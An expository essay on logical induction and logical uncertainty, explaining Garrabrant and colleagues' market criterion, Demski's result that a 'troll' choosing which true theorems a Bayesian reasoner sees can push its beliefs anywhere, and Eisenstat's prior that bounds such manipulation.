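# What a logical inductor's probability says about a sentence not yet proved or refuted

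## Probabilities for mathematical sentences and how a logical inductor sets them

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A person who knows how to compute the digits of π may not know the 87,653rd digit, and can learn it only by more calculation, not by observing the outside world. A logical inductor is a computable procedure for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty. It gives every sentence of a formal mathematical language a probability and revises those probabilities day by day as it receives new theorems. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined the idea in *Logical Induction* and proved that such procedures exist. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as "one answer" to how to assign probabilities before proof.

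What such a probability means is less obvious than how to produce one. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, had plenty of evidence behind it in 2016 but no proof. Suppose someone that year gave it a probability of 70%. The number did not describe a chance process, because nothing about the hypothesis was random, or a share of cases, because there was only one case. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model Claude, produced a proof, and two independent groups of specialists confirmed it the next day, as the Hindustan Times reported in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). The proof did not show whether 70% had been the right number. In hindsight 95% looks better and 30% looks worse, but someone who gave every famous conjecture 95% would have done just as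 well here while knowing nothing about this one. This raises the question of whether the 70% carried any information about the hypothesis, and the same question applies to every price a logical inductor sets.

### Why ordinary probability has no room for the question

The usual rules of probability carry over to sentences easily enough. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, calls an assignment of probabilities coherent if it meets three conditions: a logical truth gets probability 1, equivalent sentences get equal probabilities, and

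P(B) = P(B and A) + P(B and not A).

If A implies B, then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so P(B) equals P(A) plus P(B and not A). Since P(B and not A) cannot be negative, A cannot be more probable than B.

Coherence requires a reasoner to be at least as sure of a sentence as of anything that implies it, which causes a problem in arithmetic. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the example Garrabrant and colleagues use. If φ is true, a long enough calculation proves it from the ordinary axioms. Given those axioms, "1+1=2" then implies φ, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same argument applied to "not φ" shows that the probability of φ must be 0. Yet almost anyone who had not done the calculation would say 10%. Philosophers call this condition logical omniscience, meaning that the reasoner already believes every consequence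 of what it believes. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

Real reasoners change their minds just by thinking. Critch's seminar slides *Logical Induction* (2016) illustrate this with the claim that the 10th digit of √10 is a 7. The credence starts at 10%, then drops to 1% and then to 0% as the computation proceeds, without any new observation. Critch adds that 50% would have been a worse starting credence, and asks for a theory that implies this. Coherence can't provide one, because it rules out both 10% and 50% as starting credences.

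### Truth, proof and the sentences in between

Here, a theory is a consistent set of axioms that a computer program can list. The usual example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which consists of the basic rules for adding and multiplying natural numbers, together with the principle of mathematical induction. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program can therefore check proofs, and by going through all possible proofs in order of length, it can eventually find any theorem of PA.

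A sentence is decidable if the theory proves or refutes it, however long the proof, and independent if the theory can do neither. A sentence is undecided as long as nobody has proved or refuted it. The claim about the 87,653rd digit is decidable, but it is also undecided for a reasoner that has not yet run the calculation. A hard conjecture that is still undecided may be decidable or independent, and failing to find a proof does not reveal which.

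Truth is a further matter. An arithmetical sentence is true if it holds of the ordinary natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA, on the assumption made throughout, proves nothing false about them, so every theorem is true. The converse fails. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that theories of this kind leave some true arithmetical sentences unproved. For a decidable sentence, then, being true and being provable amount to the same thing. For an independent sentence φ, either φ or its negation is true and the theory proves neither. (Sentences about infinite sets need separate treatment, because the natural numbers alone do not settle what would make them true.)

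Coherent probabilities do allow some uncertainty about independent sentences. Yuan cites a theorem that a coherent assignment giving every theorem of PA probability 1 amounts to a probability distribution over the models of PA, the structures in which all its axioms hold. The natural numbers are one model, and there are many others. Theorems hold in every model, but an independent sentence holds in only some, so its probability can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

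But that probability then sits still. *Bayesianism in Math* (2021), a blog post by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, makes the point against anyone hoping to use Bayes' rule on conjectures. If T is a theorem then P(T) = 1, and

P(φ given T) = P(φ and T) / P(T) = P(φ).

Garrabrant and colleagues report that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, they were tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture, the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Zhang's proof would not have changed the confidence of a coherent reasoner who accepted the axioms, because such a reasoner would already have been certain of his theorem and every other theorem provable from them.

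Computability is also an obstacle. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) concludes that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute a logically omniscient probability function on the sentences of arithmetic. Such a program would give every theorem probability 1 and every refutable sentence probability 0, so rounding its answers would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. Logicians have long known that no program can do that for PA. Any computable reasoner about arithmetic must therefore break the rules of coherence somewhere on every day it runs, and it needs a standard for which violations are acceptable.

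### Sentences as shares

Garrabrant and colleagues base their standard on a stock market. Each sentence φ is a share worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence and will buy or sell at that price, so a probability of 70% is an offer to trade at 70 cents. Alongside the market runs a deductive process, which is a computable list of theorems that grows by a finite batch each day. In their standard example, the list includes by day n every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

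The customers are traders, which are programs that read the current and past prices each day and issue orders to buy and sell. Only efficient traders count, meaning that the time they take to work out the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Their orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in a price never turns a large purchase into a large sale. Continuity is required because of a sentence χ constructed to be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy χ at every price below 50 cents and sell it at every price from 50 cents up, the reasoner could not set a price at which the trader doesn't trade. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

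A bet on a sentence needs no payout to have a value, because the definition of a logical inductor measures a trader's net worth in every world that the theorems listed so far leave open. A "world" assigns true or false to every sentence. The worlds open on day n are those that make every listed theorem true and are propositionally consistent, meaning that they are free of contradictions that Boolean algebra alone can find. This excludes any world that makes "A and B" true and A false, but a world can make "1+1=2" false until that theorem is listed, because finding the mistake takes arithmetic as well as Boolean algebra.

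One of the paper's examples has a trader buy four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sell three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sell one share of Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. The trader is out of pocket by $2.47. Its net worth then depends on the world:

| | Goldbach's conjecture true | Goldbach's conjecture false |
|---|---|---|
| "1+1=2" true | +$0.53 | +$1.53 |
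| "1+1=2" false | −$6.47 | −$5.47 |

Until the deductive process lists "1+1=2", all four figures count. After that, the bottom row no longer counts, and the trader has a profit whether Goldbach's conjecture is true or false.

A trader exploits the market if these figures, taken over all days and all worlds open on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever and a trader that buys one share every day. Suppose the theorem appears on day 100. The trader's lowest figure is a loss of $49.50 on day 99, when all the shares it has bought are still worthless in some open world. From day 100 on, each share is worth $1 in every open world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit, reaching $500 by day 1,000.

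A trader can exploit a reasoner through shares in sentences that are never proved or refuted. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but can prove neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, every open world makes at least one of the two true, so the holding is worth at least $10. A reasoner that kept selling at those prices would lose without limit, even though neither sentence ever pays out. The market therefore constrains the prices of independent sentences too, but here it only pushes the prices of φ and ψ to add up to at least $1, without favouring whichever of the two is true.

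### The criterion

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

The condition weakens the older requirement that a reasoner avoid every "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability by arguing that a reasoner who violates them will accept such a set. Applied to mathematics, the requirement is too strong. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with noticing that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, so avoiding every Dutch book requires omniscience. The criterion is weaker because it considers only bookies that work in polynomial time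 and allows any finite loss. For example, a reasoner that sold "1+1=2" at 50 cents for a million days and then corrected the price would lose no more than half a million dollars to the trader above, and that loss would not by itself violate the criterion.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is a computable sequence of prices that satisfies the criterion. They build one by finding, each day, prices at which a suitable combination of traders would make no trade. They note that the algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and that its good properties hold only asymptotically, with poor bounds on how soon they set in. Many sequences meet the criterion, so two logical inductors given the same theorems can assign different probabilities to a conjecture on any given day.

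In a logical inductor, the price of every sentence φ converges to a limit, written P_∞(φ). If the price kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share at 40 cents and sell it at 60, making 20 cents each time while never risking more than the price of a share. A logical inductor can't be exploited in this way, so its prices must converge. Together, the limit prices are fully coherent, which no computable reasoner can achieve on any particular day.

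### What "information about truth" could mean

An objection from 2018, first made against a different system, is that beliefs about an undecided sentence carry no information because they can be pushed anywhere within fixed bounds. Whether this is true of logical inductors depends on which of at least three meanings of "information" is used.

The most demanding claim is that, before any proof or disproof, the price of a single sentence is already high if the sentence is true and low if it is false. This is what people usually want from a probability for a famous conjecture. It is hard to test, as the Riemann hypothesis example showed, because a single sentence has only one truth value to compare with the price. A price of 70 cents on a true sentence supports this claim only if there is some reason to think that the same procedure would have priced a similar false sentence lower.

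A weaker possibility is that prices across a family of sentences match how often its members are true. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as a mark of good reasoning, because a reasoner is unreliable if the things it puts at 30% turn out true 80% of the time. Suppose one in ten sentences on a long list is true. Pricing every sentence at 10 cents gives an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.25 at 50 cents, which supports Critch's remark that 50% is the worse place to start. The 10-cent price is therefore informative about the list as a whole, but not about which sentences are true, since they all have the same price.

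Or the information might lie in the limit, with P_∞(φ) differing between true and false sentences. This holds for all decidable sentences, because the limit price is 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refutable sentence, and PA by assumption proves nothing false. But it is easy to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner could price every sentence at 0, search through all proofs, and move a sentence to 1 on finding a proof of it. That reasoner also ends up right about every decidable sentence, yet its price for an unproved sentence reflects only that it has not found a proof. Independent sentences are a much harder test. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor's limit price for such a sentence lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it never reaches the truth value, and the question becomes whether true independent sentences end up priced higher than false ones.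 If they do not, no proof from the theory will ever correct the prices.

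## A Bayesian mathematician misled by true theorems

Bayes' rule is the most familiar way to learn from evidence, so it is natural to design a mathematical reasoner that applies the rule to theorems. The reasoner starts with a prior, a probability for every sentence. When someone shows it a theorem t, it conditions on t by replacing its probability for each sentence x with P(x given t). A computable reasoner can learn from this because, unlike a perfectly coherent one, it is not already certain of every theorem.

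Abram Demski showed that a person who chooses which true theorems a Bayesian reasoner sees, and in what order, can push its belief in an undecided sentence as low or as high as they like. He calls this trolling. In *An Untrollable Mathematician* he describes it as "about as bad as could be", because the troll can drive the belief up and down any number of times. Demski's result does not apply to logical inductors, since they do not revise their prices by conditioning, but the 2018 objection about undecided sentences came out of a discussion of trolling.

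The proof below is mainly Garrabrant's. It assumes that a program can compute the prior and that the prior is propositionally consistent, meaning that its probabilities obey the rules of coherence that can be checked with Boolean algebra alone. The prior must also give probability 0 only to sentences that Boolean algebra alone can refute, because a reasoner cannot condition on a sentence with probability 0. These assumptions are modest, and a reasoner that violated them would seem worse for it.

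### No program can sort theorems from refutable sentences

The proof rests on the same limit that keeps a computable reasoner from being fully coherent. No program can take any sentence of arithmetic and, after a finite time, output yes or no, with yes for every theorem of PA and no for every refutable sentence. This is true even if the program may output either answer for independent sentences.

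A search through all proofs can't sort every sentence, because it runs forever on an independent one. Stopping the search after a fixed time doesn't work either, since some theorems have proofs too long to find in that time.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a short argument in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, which is adapted here to sentences, and notes that Stephen Kleene's 1967 textbook contains much the same one. If a sorter existed, someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program M, gives the sorter the sentence "M, run on its own text, answers yes", and returns the opposite of the sorter's answer. D always stops, because the sorter does, so D run on its own text must answer yes or no. If D answers yes, PA can prove that it does by writing out the calculation, so the sorter must answer yes to the sentence, which makes D answer no. If D answers no,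 PA can refute the sentence in the same way, so the sorter must answer no, which makes D answer yes. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no sorter.

Logicians call two sets computably inseparable when no program can sort them like this. *Pour-El's Landscape* (Kurahashi and Visser, 2023) traces the result for an arithmetic much weaker than PA to Raymond Smullyan's work in 1958. Adding axioms does not remove the problem, because a sorter for the stronger theory would also sort the theorems and refutable sentences of the weaker one. *Effective inseparability and some applications in meta-mathematics* (2022) gives a general condition that is enough for inseparability: for every yes-or-no question about numbers that a program can settle, the theory proves the right answer in each case.

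### How a true theorem lowers a belief

Suppose the reasoner gives an undecided sentence x a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A program can then compute P(y given x) for any sentence y and answer yes if it is above 1/2 and no otherwise. Because this program always stops, it must give the wrong answer for at least one decidable sentence. If it wrongly answers no to a theorem t, then P(t given x) is at most 1/2. If it wrongly answers yes to a refutable sentence c, then P(c given x) is above 1/2, so the theorem "not c" has a probability below 1/2 given x.

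So there is always some theorem t that the reasoner, supposing x, considers no more likely than a coin flip. The troll can find one by listing theorems and computing P(t given x) for each until a low enough figure turns up. (If the program can only approximate its probabilities, the same argument works with a limit slightly above 1/2.)

The troll does not show the reasoner t itself. It shows "x implies t", which is a theorem because t is one. Boolean algebra tells the reasoner that this implication rules out exactly one combination, in which x is true and t is false. Where x is false, the implication holds automatically. Conditioning on it therefore removes some of the probability that the reasoner had given to x and none of what it had given to "not x". Then everything that is left scales up to a total of 1. In terms of odds, meaning P(x) divided by P(not x),

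new odds of x = old odds of x × P(t given x).

Suppose that P(x) = 0.5 and P(t given x) = 0.4. The reasoner's probabilities change like this:

| | Before | After "x implies t" |
|---|---|---|
| x true, t true | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| x true, t false | 0.30 | 0 |
| x false | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The probability of x has dropped from 0.5 to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. A second theorem of the same strength multiplies the odds by 0.4 again and lowers the probability of x to about 0.14. The troll can always find a theorem that at least halves the odds, so ten of them cut even odds to at most 1 to 1,024. It can keep going because the revised beliefs are still computable and propositionally consistent, so it can search for another suitable t.

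The factor of 1/2 affects only how fast the odds fall, as a reader of Demski's *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* pointed out. Theorems to which the reasoner gave 90% probability would also lower the odds, but it would take 22 of them to cut the odds by a factor of ten.

In the same discussion, another reader compared trolling to the effect of the Banach–Tarski paradox on people's trust in the axiom of choice, which concerns infinite sets. Given that axiom, one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Some people trust the axiom less when they hear this, which is reasonable if they doubt the conclusion and have no separate proof of it.

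In trolling, t has a separate proof, which the troll withholds. Every sentence implies any theorem, so someone who knows t learns nothing about x from the fact that x implies t. Suppose the reasoner also gave t a probability of 0.4 given "not x". If the troll now showed it t, the reasoner would remove 0.3 of the 0.5 it had given to "not x". That would leave 0.2 each for x and "not x", so the probability of x would return to 0.5.

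To raise x, the troll applies the same steps to "not x". It finds a theorem t for which P(t given not x) is at most 1/2, then shows the reasoner "not x implies t". This at least doubles the odds of x. Starting from 0.14, two theorems for which that probability is 0.4 bring x back to 0.5, and two more take it to 0.86. If x is independent, no proof will ever stop this. The troll can even insert its chosen theorems into a complete list of the theorems of PA, so that the reasoner eventually sees all of them and its belief in x still never settles.

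Demski also considered a reasoner that conditions on "t is provable" instead of on t. He showed that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, although slightly different requirements determine which sentences' probabilities the troll can change.

### What the reasoner's belief depends on

Conditioning on two theorems gives the same result in either order, so the reasoner is misled because of which theorems arrive early. At any moment it has seen only finitely many of the infinitely many theorems. Two reasoners with the same prior and the same axioms could therefore disagree on the same day, one giving x a probability of 1% and the other 99%, without either having seen anything false. Someone who knew only these two figures could infer that the reasoners had seen different theorems, but would have no reason to think x true or false.

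Trolling works on decidable sentences as well as independent ones, until a proof or disproof arrives. Suppose x is a theorem whose shortest proof will take a year to find. If the reasoner starts at even odds, a troll can use ten theorems to bring the reasoner's belief in x below 1 in 1,000, then hold it there for the rest of the year. The probability is therefore close to 0, even though x is true, during the only period when it would be useful, before a proof settles the question.

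The troll can also mislead the reasoner about many sentences at once. Take a hundred claims about different distant digits of π, and suppose the troll has already calculated those digits. It takes whichever is true of each claim and its negation, and joins the hundred truths with "or" into one long sentence w. The reasoner will probably start out nearly certain of w, since w is false only if all hundred parts are. But the halving trick works from any starting probability below 1, so with enough theorems the troll can bring the probability of w below 0.1%. Each of the hundred truths implies w by Boolean algebra alone, so none of them can be more probable than w. The reasoner now gives every true claim on the list a probability below 0.1% and every false one a probability above 99.9%.

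Few reasoners will meet a deliberate troll. Demski was more worried that a reasoner might troll itself, because it has to choose which proofs to look for next, and a bad choice can have the same effect as a hostile one. Suppose a mathematician doubts a conjecture x and spends a year working out its strange consequences. She will prove many theorems of the form "x implies t" and few of the form "not x implies t". If she conditions on each theorem as she proves it, her doubts will grow, even though the imbalance only reflects where she chose to look.

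One possible repair is to follow every "x implies t" with "not x implies t". But the two implications together are equivalent to t, and conditioning on t can still change the odds of x, multiplying them by the ratio of P(t given x) to P(t given not x). When Demski proved the theorem, he did not know whether any order of proofs would make such a reasoner's beliefs converge.

### Whether it helps to model whoever selects the theorems

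A natural reply is that the reasoner made an elementary mistake by conditioning on each theorem while ignoring how it came to see that theorem rather than another. The glossary entry *filtered evidence* defines the term as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis, and adds that such evidence can still be useful to a careful reader.

Fang, Hawkins and colleagues study the everyday version of the problem. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved and leaves out that most did not. A listener can guard against this by considering the speaker's agenda. Suppose the investigator describes ten patients who all improved. If they were chosen at random from a large trial, the report would be strong evidence for the drug. But if the listener knows that the investigator would pick ten improved patients whenever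 the trial had ten, the report shows only that at least ten improved.

The same correction seems to work against a troll. A reasoner that expects "x implies t" to appear whether x is true or false should hardly change its mind when it does. If the reasoner predicts the troll well, it is already nearly certain of the next implication. So unless x is already very improbable, P(t given x), the factor that multiplies the odds of x, must be close to 1, and the odds barely move. If the reasoner's predictions improved quickly enough, even infinitely many theorems would have a limited effect. For example, the factors 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on multiply to about 0.58, so the odds of x would never fall by as much as half.

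Demski proved that no computable prior of this kind can keep its predictions that good. His proof uses a troll that does no clever searching. It goes through the theorems of PA in a fixed order, t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, and shows the reasoner "x implies t₁", then "x implies t₂", and so on. The reasoner may even know the troll's program. After n steps, the odds of x are the original odds multiplied by

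P(t₁ and t₂ and … and tₙ given x).

This number can only fall or stay the same as n grows. Suppose it levelled off above zero, say at 0.3. Once it had fallen to 0.31, the reasoner would have to give any further batch of theorems a probability of at least 0.3/0.31, or about 97%, supposing x and the theorems listed so far. Every theorem would then get at least that probability, and every refutable sentence at most about 3%. A program could tell them apart by checking whether the probability was above 1/2, which would make it a sorter. Since there are no sorters, the number must fall to zero, and the reasoner's belief in x falls to zero with it.

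The reasoner may have far more computing power than this troll and still lose. To predict the troll perfectly, it would have to believe all the theorems of PA at once, and no computable prior assigns a positive probability to all of them being true together. Demski lists three ways out: making the prior uncomputable, giving up some of its consistency, or accepting a prior that never becomes sure of a perfectly regular pattern. Sam Eisenstat's prior takes the third. It treats each new theorem as a random draw, however regular the list has been, so it never learns to predict the pattern, but its beliefs stay within fixed bounds.

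A fast reasoner can also defend itself by proving t before the troll brings it up. Once it has conditioned on t, it learns nothing new from "x implies t". This works only if the reasoner doesn't rearrange its own search to keep ahead of the troll, since the troll would then still be steering it. The reasoner can also still be misled by the order its own search happens to follow.

The result about the predictable troll does not establish how fast the belief falls. A troll that searches for suitable theorems can halve the odds each time, but against the predictable one a good reasoner's belief might fall too slowly to notice. Modelling the source could therefore still help a great deal in practice, although Demski ruled out a guarantee that it will always be enough.

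Demski returned to the subject in a March 2020 post, "Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard". The reasoner is now a listener that distinguishes a statement from the fact that a speaker made it. It trusts the speaker never to say anything false, gives some probability to every program the speaker might be using to list statements, and never gives a sentence and its negation more than 1 in total. Demski argues that no computable listener can meet all these conditions. One of the possible programs lists the theorems of PA. If the speaker keeps to that list for long enough, the listener becomes more than 50% sure that the speaker will keep to it forever. It then expects to hear every theorem eventually and, because it trusts the speaker, must already give each of them more than 50%. Its probabilities would once again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. The listener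 can easily predict the speaker's next statement, but it cannot work out everything that follows from the statements still to come.

*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski from November 2023, describes a more practical case. A reader faces two camps of news sources, all of unknown reliability. Believing either camp makes most of its sources look trustworthy and most of the other camp's look untrustworthy. This serious problem comes from not knowing whom to trust. Demski's listener, however, rightly trusts its only source completely and still has no computable way to decide what to believe.

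## A Bayesian prior that cannot be trolled without limit, and the objection to it

In January 2018 Demski published *An Untrollable Mathematician*, working largely from Sam Eisenstat's notes. It describes a computable prior, devised by Eisenstat, that no choice of true theorems can push arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. A reasoner that uses this prior still learns by Bayes' rule, and its beliefs settle as theorems come in. The trolling theorem, which covers computable reasoners that condition on the theorems themselves, therefore does not apply to it. Two months later Demski posted an illustrated version, and one of its readers objected that beliefs about undecided sentences carry no information.

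### Theorems as random announcements

The prior begins with a fixed set of positive weights μ(S), one for each sentence S, which add up to 1. Since there are infinitely many sentences, nearly all the weights must be tiny.

The reasoner imagines an announcer who draws sentences at random, using the weights as probabilities. The announcer discards a sentence and draws again only if Boolean algebra is enough to show that it contradicts the earlier announcements. This process continues forever, and the prior probability of S is the probability that the announcer announces S at some point.

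S or "not S" is sure to be drawn eventually, because at every draw at least one of them is consistent with the sentences already drawn. If each has a weight of 0.01, the chance of going 500 draws without either is below 1%. Appel's *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (2018) identifies this guarantee as what makes the prior computable to any desired accuracy. A program can work through the likely sequences up to a length by which S or "not S" has almost certainly appeared, and ignore the small remainder. An older prior by Demski drew sentences in much the same way but required full logical consistency, which no program can check.

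Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the imagined announcements as the theorems the reasoner will see. When someone proves t, the reasoner conditions on t having been the next announcement, rather than on t itself. It then expects the announcer to keep drawing at random, with t added to the sentences that later draws must not contradict.

This puts limits on what a troll can do. Suppose that the theorems so far leave both S and "not S" open. The announcer might draw S next, and the chance of this is at least μ(S), since throwing away contradictory sentences only makes the remaining ones more likely. The probability of S therefore can't be lower than μ(S). By the same argument, the probability of "not S" can't be lower than μ(not S), so

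μ(S) ≤ P(S) ≤ 1 − μ(not S).

These bounds hold no matter how many theorems the reasoner has seen or who chose them. A troll can halve an ordinary Bayesian's odds on a sentence S as often as it likes by announcing "S implies t" for suitable theorems t. If S starts at probability 0.5 and has a weight of 0.01, seven halvings would take its probability below 0.01, so Eisenstat's prior allows at most six. Further implications may lower P(S), but they cannot remove the chance that S itself comes next.

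### A case with five sentences

A small example shows how the probabilities work. Suppose the only sentences are A, "not A", B, "not B" and "A implies B", each with a weight of 1/5. The probability of A is the average of its chances after each possible first announcement:

| First announcement | What happens next | Chance that A turns out true |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing more to settle | 1 |
| not A | Nothing more to settle | 0 |
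| B | "A implies B" adds nothing, so A and "not A" are equally likely to come first | 1/2 |
| not B | A would make A true, while "not A" or "A implies B" would make it false | 1/3 |
| A implies B | Depends on which of the other four sentences comes next | 3/8 |

The last row needs one more step of calculation. Repeating "A implies B" changes nothing, so the next announcement that matters is equally likely to be any of the other four. The probability of A becomes 1 if that announcement is A, 0 if it is "not A", 1/2 if it is B, and 0 if it is "not B", because A implies B. The average is (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 0)/4, or 3/8.

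Averaging all five rows gives

P(A) = (1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 3/8)/5 = 53/120,

or about 0.44. This is below 1/2 even though A and "not A" have the same weight. The reason is that the language contains an implication that can count against A and no matching one that can count in its favour. The 0.44 therefore comes from the choice of sentences and weights, before the reasoner has learned anything about A.

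If "A implies B" is the first theorem, P(A) falls from about 0.44 to 0.375. An ordinary Bayesian with the same starting beliefs would lower it slightly further, to about 0.36. Those beliefs give a probability of 37/120 that A and B are both true and 104/120 that the implication is true, so conditioning on the truth of the implication gives P(A) = 37/104. This removes every case in which A is true and B is false, as though the implication had been a fixed fact from the start, while Eisenstat's reasoner treats the implication as one random draw and works out the chances of what might follow.

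Suppose B is the second theorem. P(A) rises to 1/2, because the implication no longer gives any reason to doubt A. If B had come first, P(A) would have gone straight to 1/2, and "A implies B" would then have left it there. The order of the theorems affects P(A) after the first one but not after both.

In this example, the general bounds on A's probability are 1/5 and 4/5, but while A is undecided, its probability can only be 53/120, 3/8, 1/2 or 1/3. The bounds therefore limit how far a troll can move a belief, but don't show that a troll can move it that far.

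### The objection and the reply

The reader of Demski's illustrated post suspected that a troll could use much the same method as before to drive a belief up and down within the bounds. If so, the reader argued, the belief at any stage would be essentially arbitrary apart from the bounds. Until someone proved or refuted the sentence, a troll could have manipulated any information the reasoner's probability gave about its truth beyond those bounds.

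The troll in the five-sentence example can't get near the bounds, so the reader's suspicion is not always right. But in a realistic language the bounds are usually so wide that they offer little reassurance. If S and "not S" each have a weight of 0.01, the bounds are 0.01 and 0.99. They would allow the probability of S to be 2% one month and 98% the next, without a proof or disproof in between.

Since the weights add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 0.01 or more. Another reader concluded more generally that, for any margin above zero, the bounds keep the probabilities of only finitely many sentences at least that far from both 0 and 1. This is awkward for long families of similar sentences, such as the claims that the first, second, third and later decimal digits of √2 are even. The weights of these claims must shrink towards zero, so the prior guarantees less and less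 protection against trolling further down the list, although a claim about the millionth digit is no more suspicious than one about the tenth.

A reply in the same discussion began by pointing out that the beliefs are not arbitrary, because they come from a probability distribution over propositionally consistent worlds. This doesn't answer the objection, because the reasoners in the trolling theorem also had propositionally consistent probabilities, and a troll could still push their beliefs as high or low as it liked.

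The reply's other point was that the beliefs converge, even for a sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute. By contrast, a troll can keep moving an ordinary Bayesian's belief in such a sentence forever. If convergence holds for every order of theorems, the troll's influence must eventually fade.

### Why the beliefs converge

The proof has to show that P(S) converges to a single number. This is immediate if the theorems ever settle S, because P(S) then becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. The difficult case is when they never settle S. The argument below uses a simplification that a reader suggested in the comments on *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

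Suppose again that S and "not S" each have a weight of 0.01, and choose a margin of 5 percentage points. Because all the weights add to 1, some finite group of sentences, which we can call the core, includes S and "not S" and carries all but at most 0.0005 of the total weight. On any day, the sentences outside the core have a combined weight of at most 0.0005, while at least one of S and "not S" is available with a weight of 0.01. The chance that the announcer draws a sentence from outside the core before drawing S or "not S" is therefore at most 0.0005/0.0105, or just under 5%.

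So from any day onwards, there is a chance of more than 95% that the imagined announcer will settle S using core sentences alone. Past theorems can affect how that happens only by excluding some combinations of truth values for the core sentences. In the five-sentence example, P(A) is 53/120 when all four combinations of truth values for A and B are open. "A implies B" excludes the combination in which A is true and B is false, which lowers P(A) to 3/8.

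The core is finite, so it has finitely many combinations. New theorems can exclude combinations but never bring one back, so after some day no more are excluded. From then on, the chance that S comes before "not S" in draws from the core alone is a fixed number, q. P(S) can differ from q only because the announcer might draw something from outside the core first, and the chance of that is below 5%, so P(S) stays within 5 points of q. The same argument works for any smaller margin, with a larger core and perhaps a later day, so P(S) converges.

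The limit does not depend on the order of the theorems. If a collection of theorems excludes a combination, finitely many of them are enough to exclude it, and those all arrive eventually in any order. Two reasoners with the same weights who eventually see the same theorems therefore end up with the same open combinations and the same limits. If the theorems include everything that PA proves, the limits are fully coherent. They form a probability distribution over the completions of PA, which are the consistent extensions of PA that settle every sentence.

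This prevents a troll from changing the limit by reordering the theorems, but not by withholding some forever. In the five-sentence example, if a troll announces "A implies B" but never announces B, P(A) ends at 3/8 instead of the 1/2 it would have reached had B been announced too.

The proof also gives no date by which a belief will have settled, and no program can compute one in general for the theorems of PA. If a program could compute the last day on which a combination disappears from a core containing S, someone could wait until that day and check whether S was still open. If it was, PA would never refute S. This would give a way to decide which sentences PA refutes, which no program can do. A reasoner therefore has no general way to know whether a new theorem might still change its current belief in S a great deal.

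### How large swings use up the weights

A simplified example helps explain why a troll can make only a limited number of large changes to the probability. The example ignores most of the logical connections between sentences, so it does not prove a bound.

Let S and "not S" each have a weight of 0.01, so that P(S) starts at 0.5. A troll announces "S implies t" for a number of theorems t that the reasoner hasn't yet seen. If the announcer later draws "not t" for any of them, S must be false. Let w be the total weight of these negations, and ignore all other sentences. S then turns out true only if the announcer draws it before "not S" and before any of the negations:

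P(S) = 0.01/(0.02 + w).

If w is 0.08, P(S) drops to 0.1. The troll can bring it back to 0.5 by announcing the theorems t themselves, which stops the announcer from drawing their negations. Those theorems can then no longer affect P(S), so to lower it again the troll needs new theorems whose negations still have weight. The total weight available for all such swings is at most 0.98.

| P(S) falls from 0.5 to | Weight used up each time | Greatest number of swings |
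|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.005 | 196 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 2 |

An ordinary Bayesian has no such budget. With Eisenstat's prior, once the theorems with heavily weighted negations have appeared, the others have little effect.

The figures in the table are not limits for real mathematics. Compound sentences such as "t or S" also have weights, and a troll might use them to cause a swing while using up less weight. The convergence proof guarantees that swings of any given size will stop, but not that they will stop after twelve. The number of swings also depends heavily on the weight of the sentence. If S and "not S" had weights of only 0.0001, each fall to 0.1 would use up 0.0008, and the same simplified calculation would allow more than 1,200 of them.

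### What convergence leaves unanswered

Convergence doesn't answer the objection for a decidable sentence. The belief reaches the right value only because a proof or disproof eventually arrives, and the reader was asking about the time before then. In the simplified example, a troll could keep the probability of a true sentence at 0.1 until the day before its proof appeared. Someone who saw the 0.1 without knowing how the theorems had been chosen would have little reason to think the sentence false.

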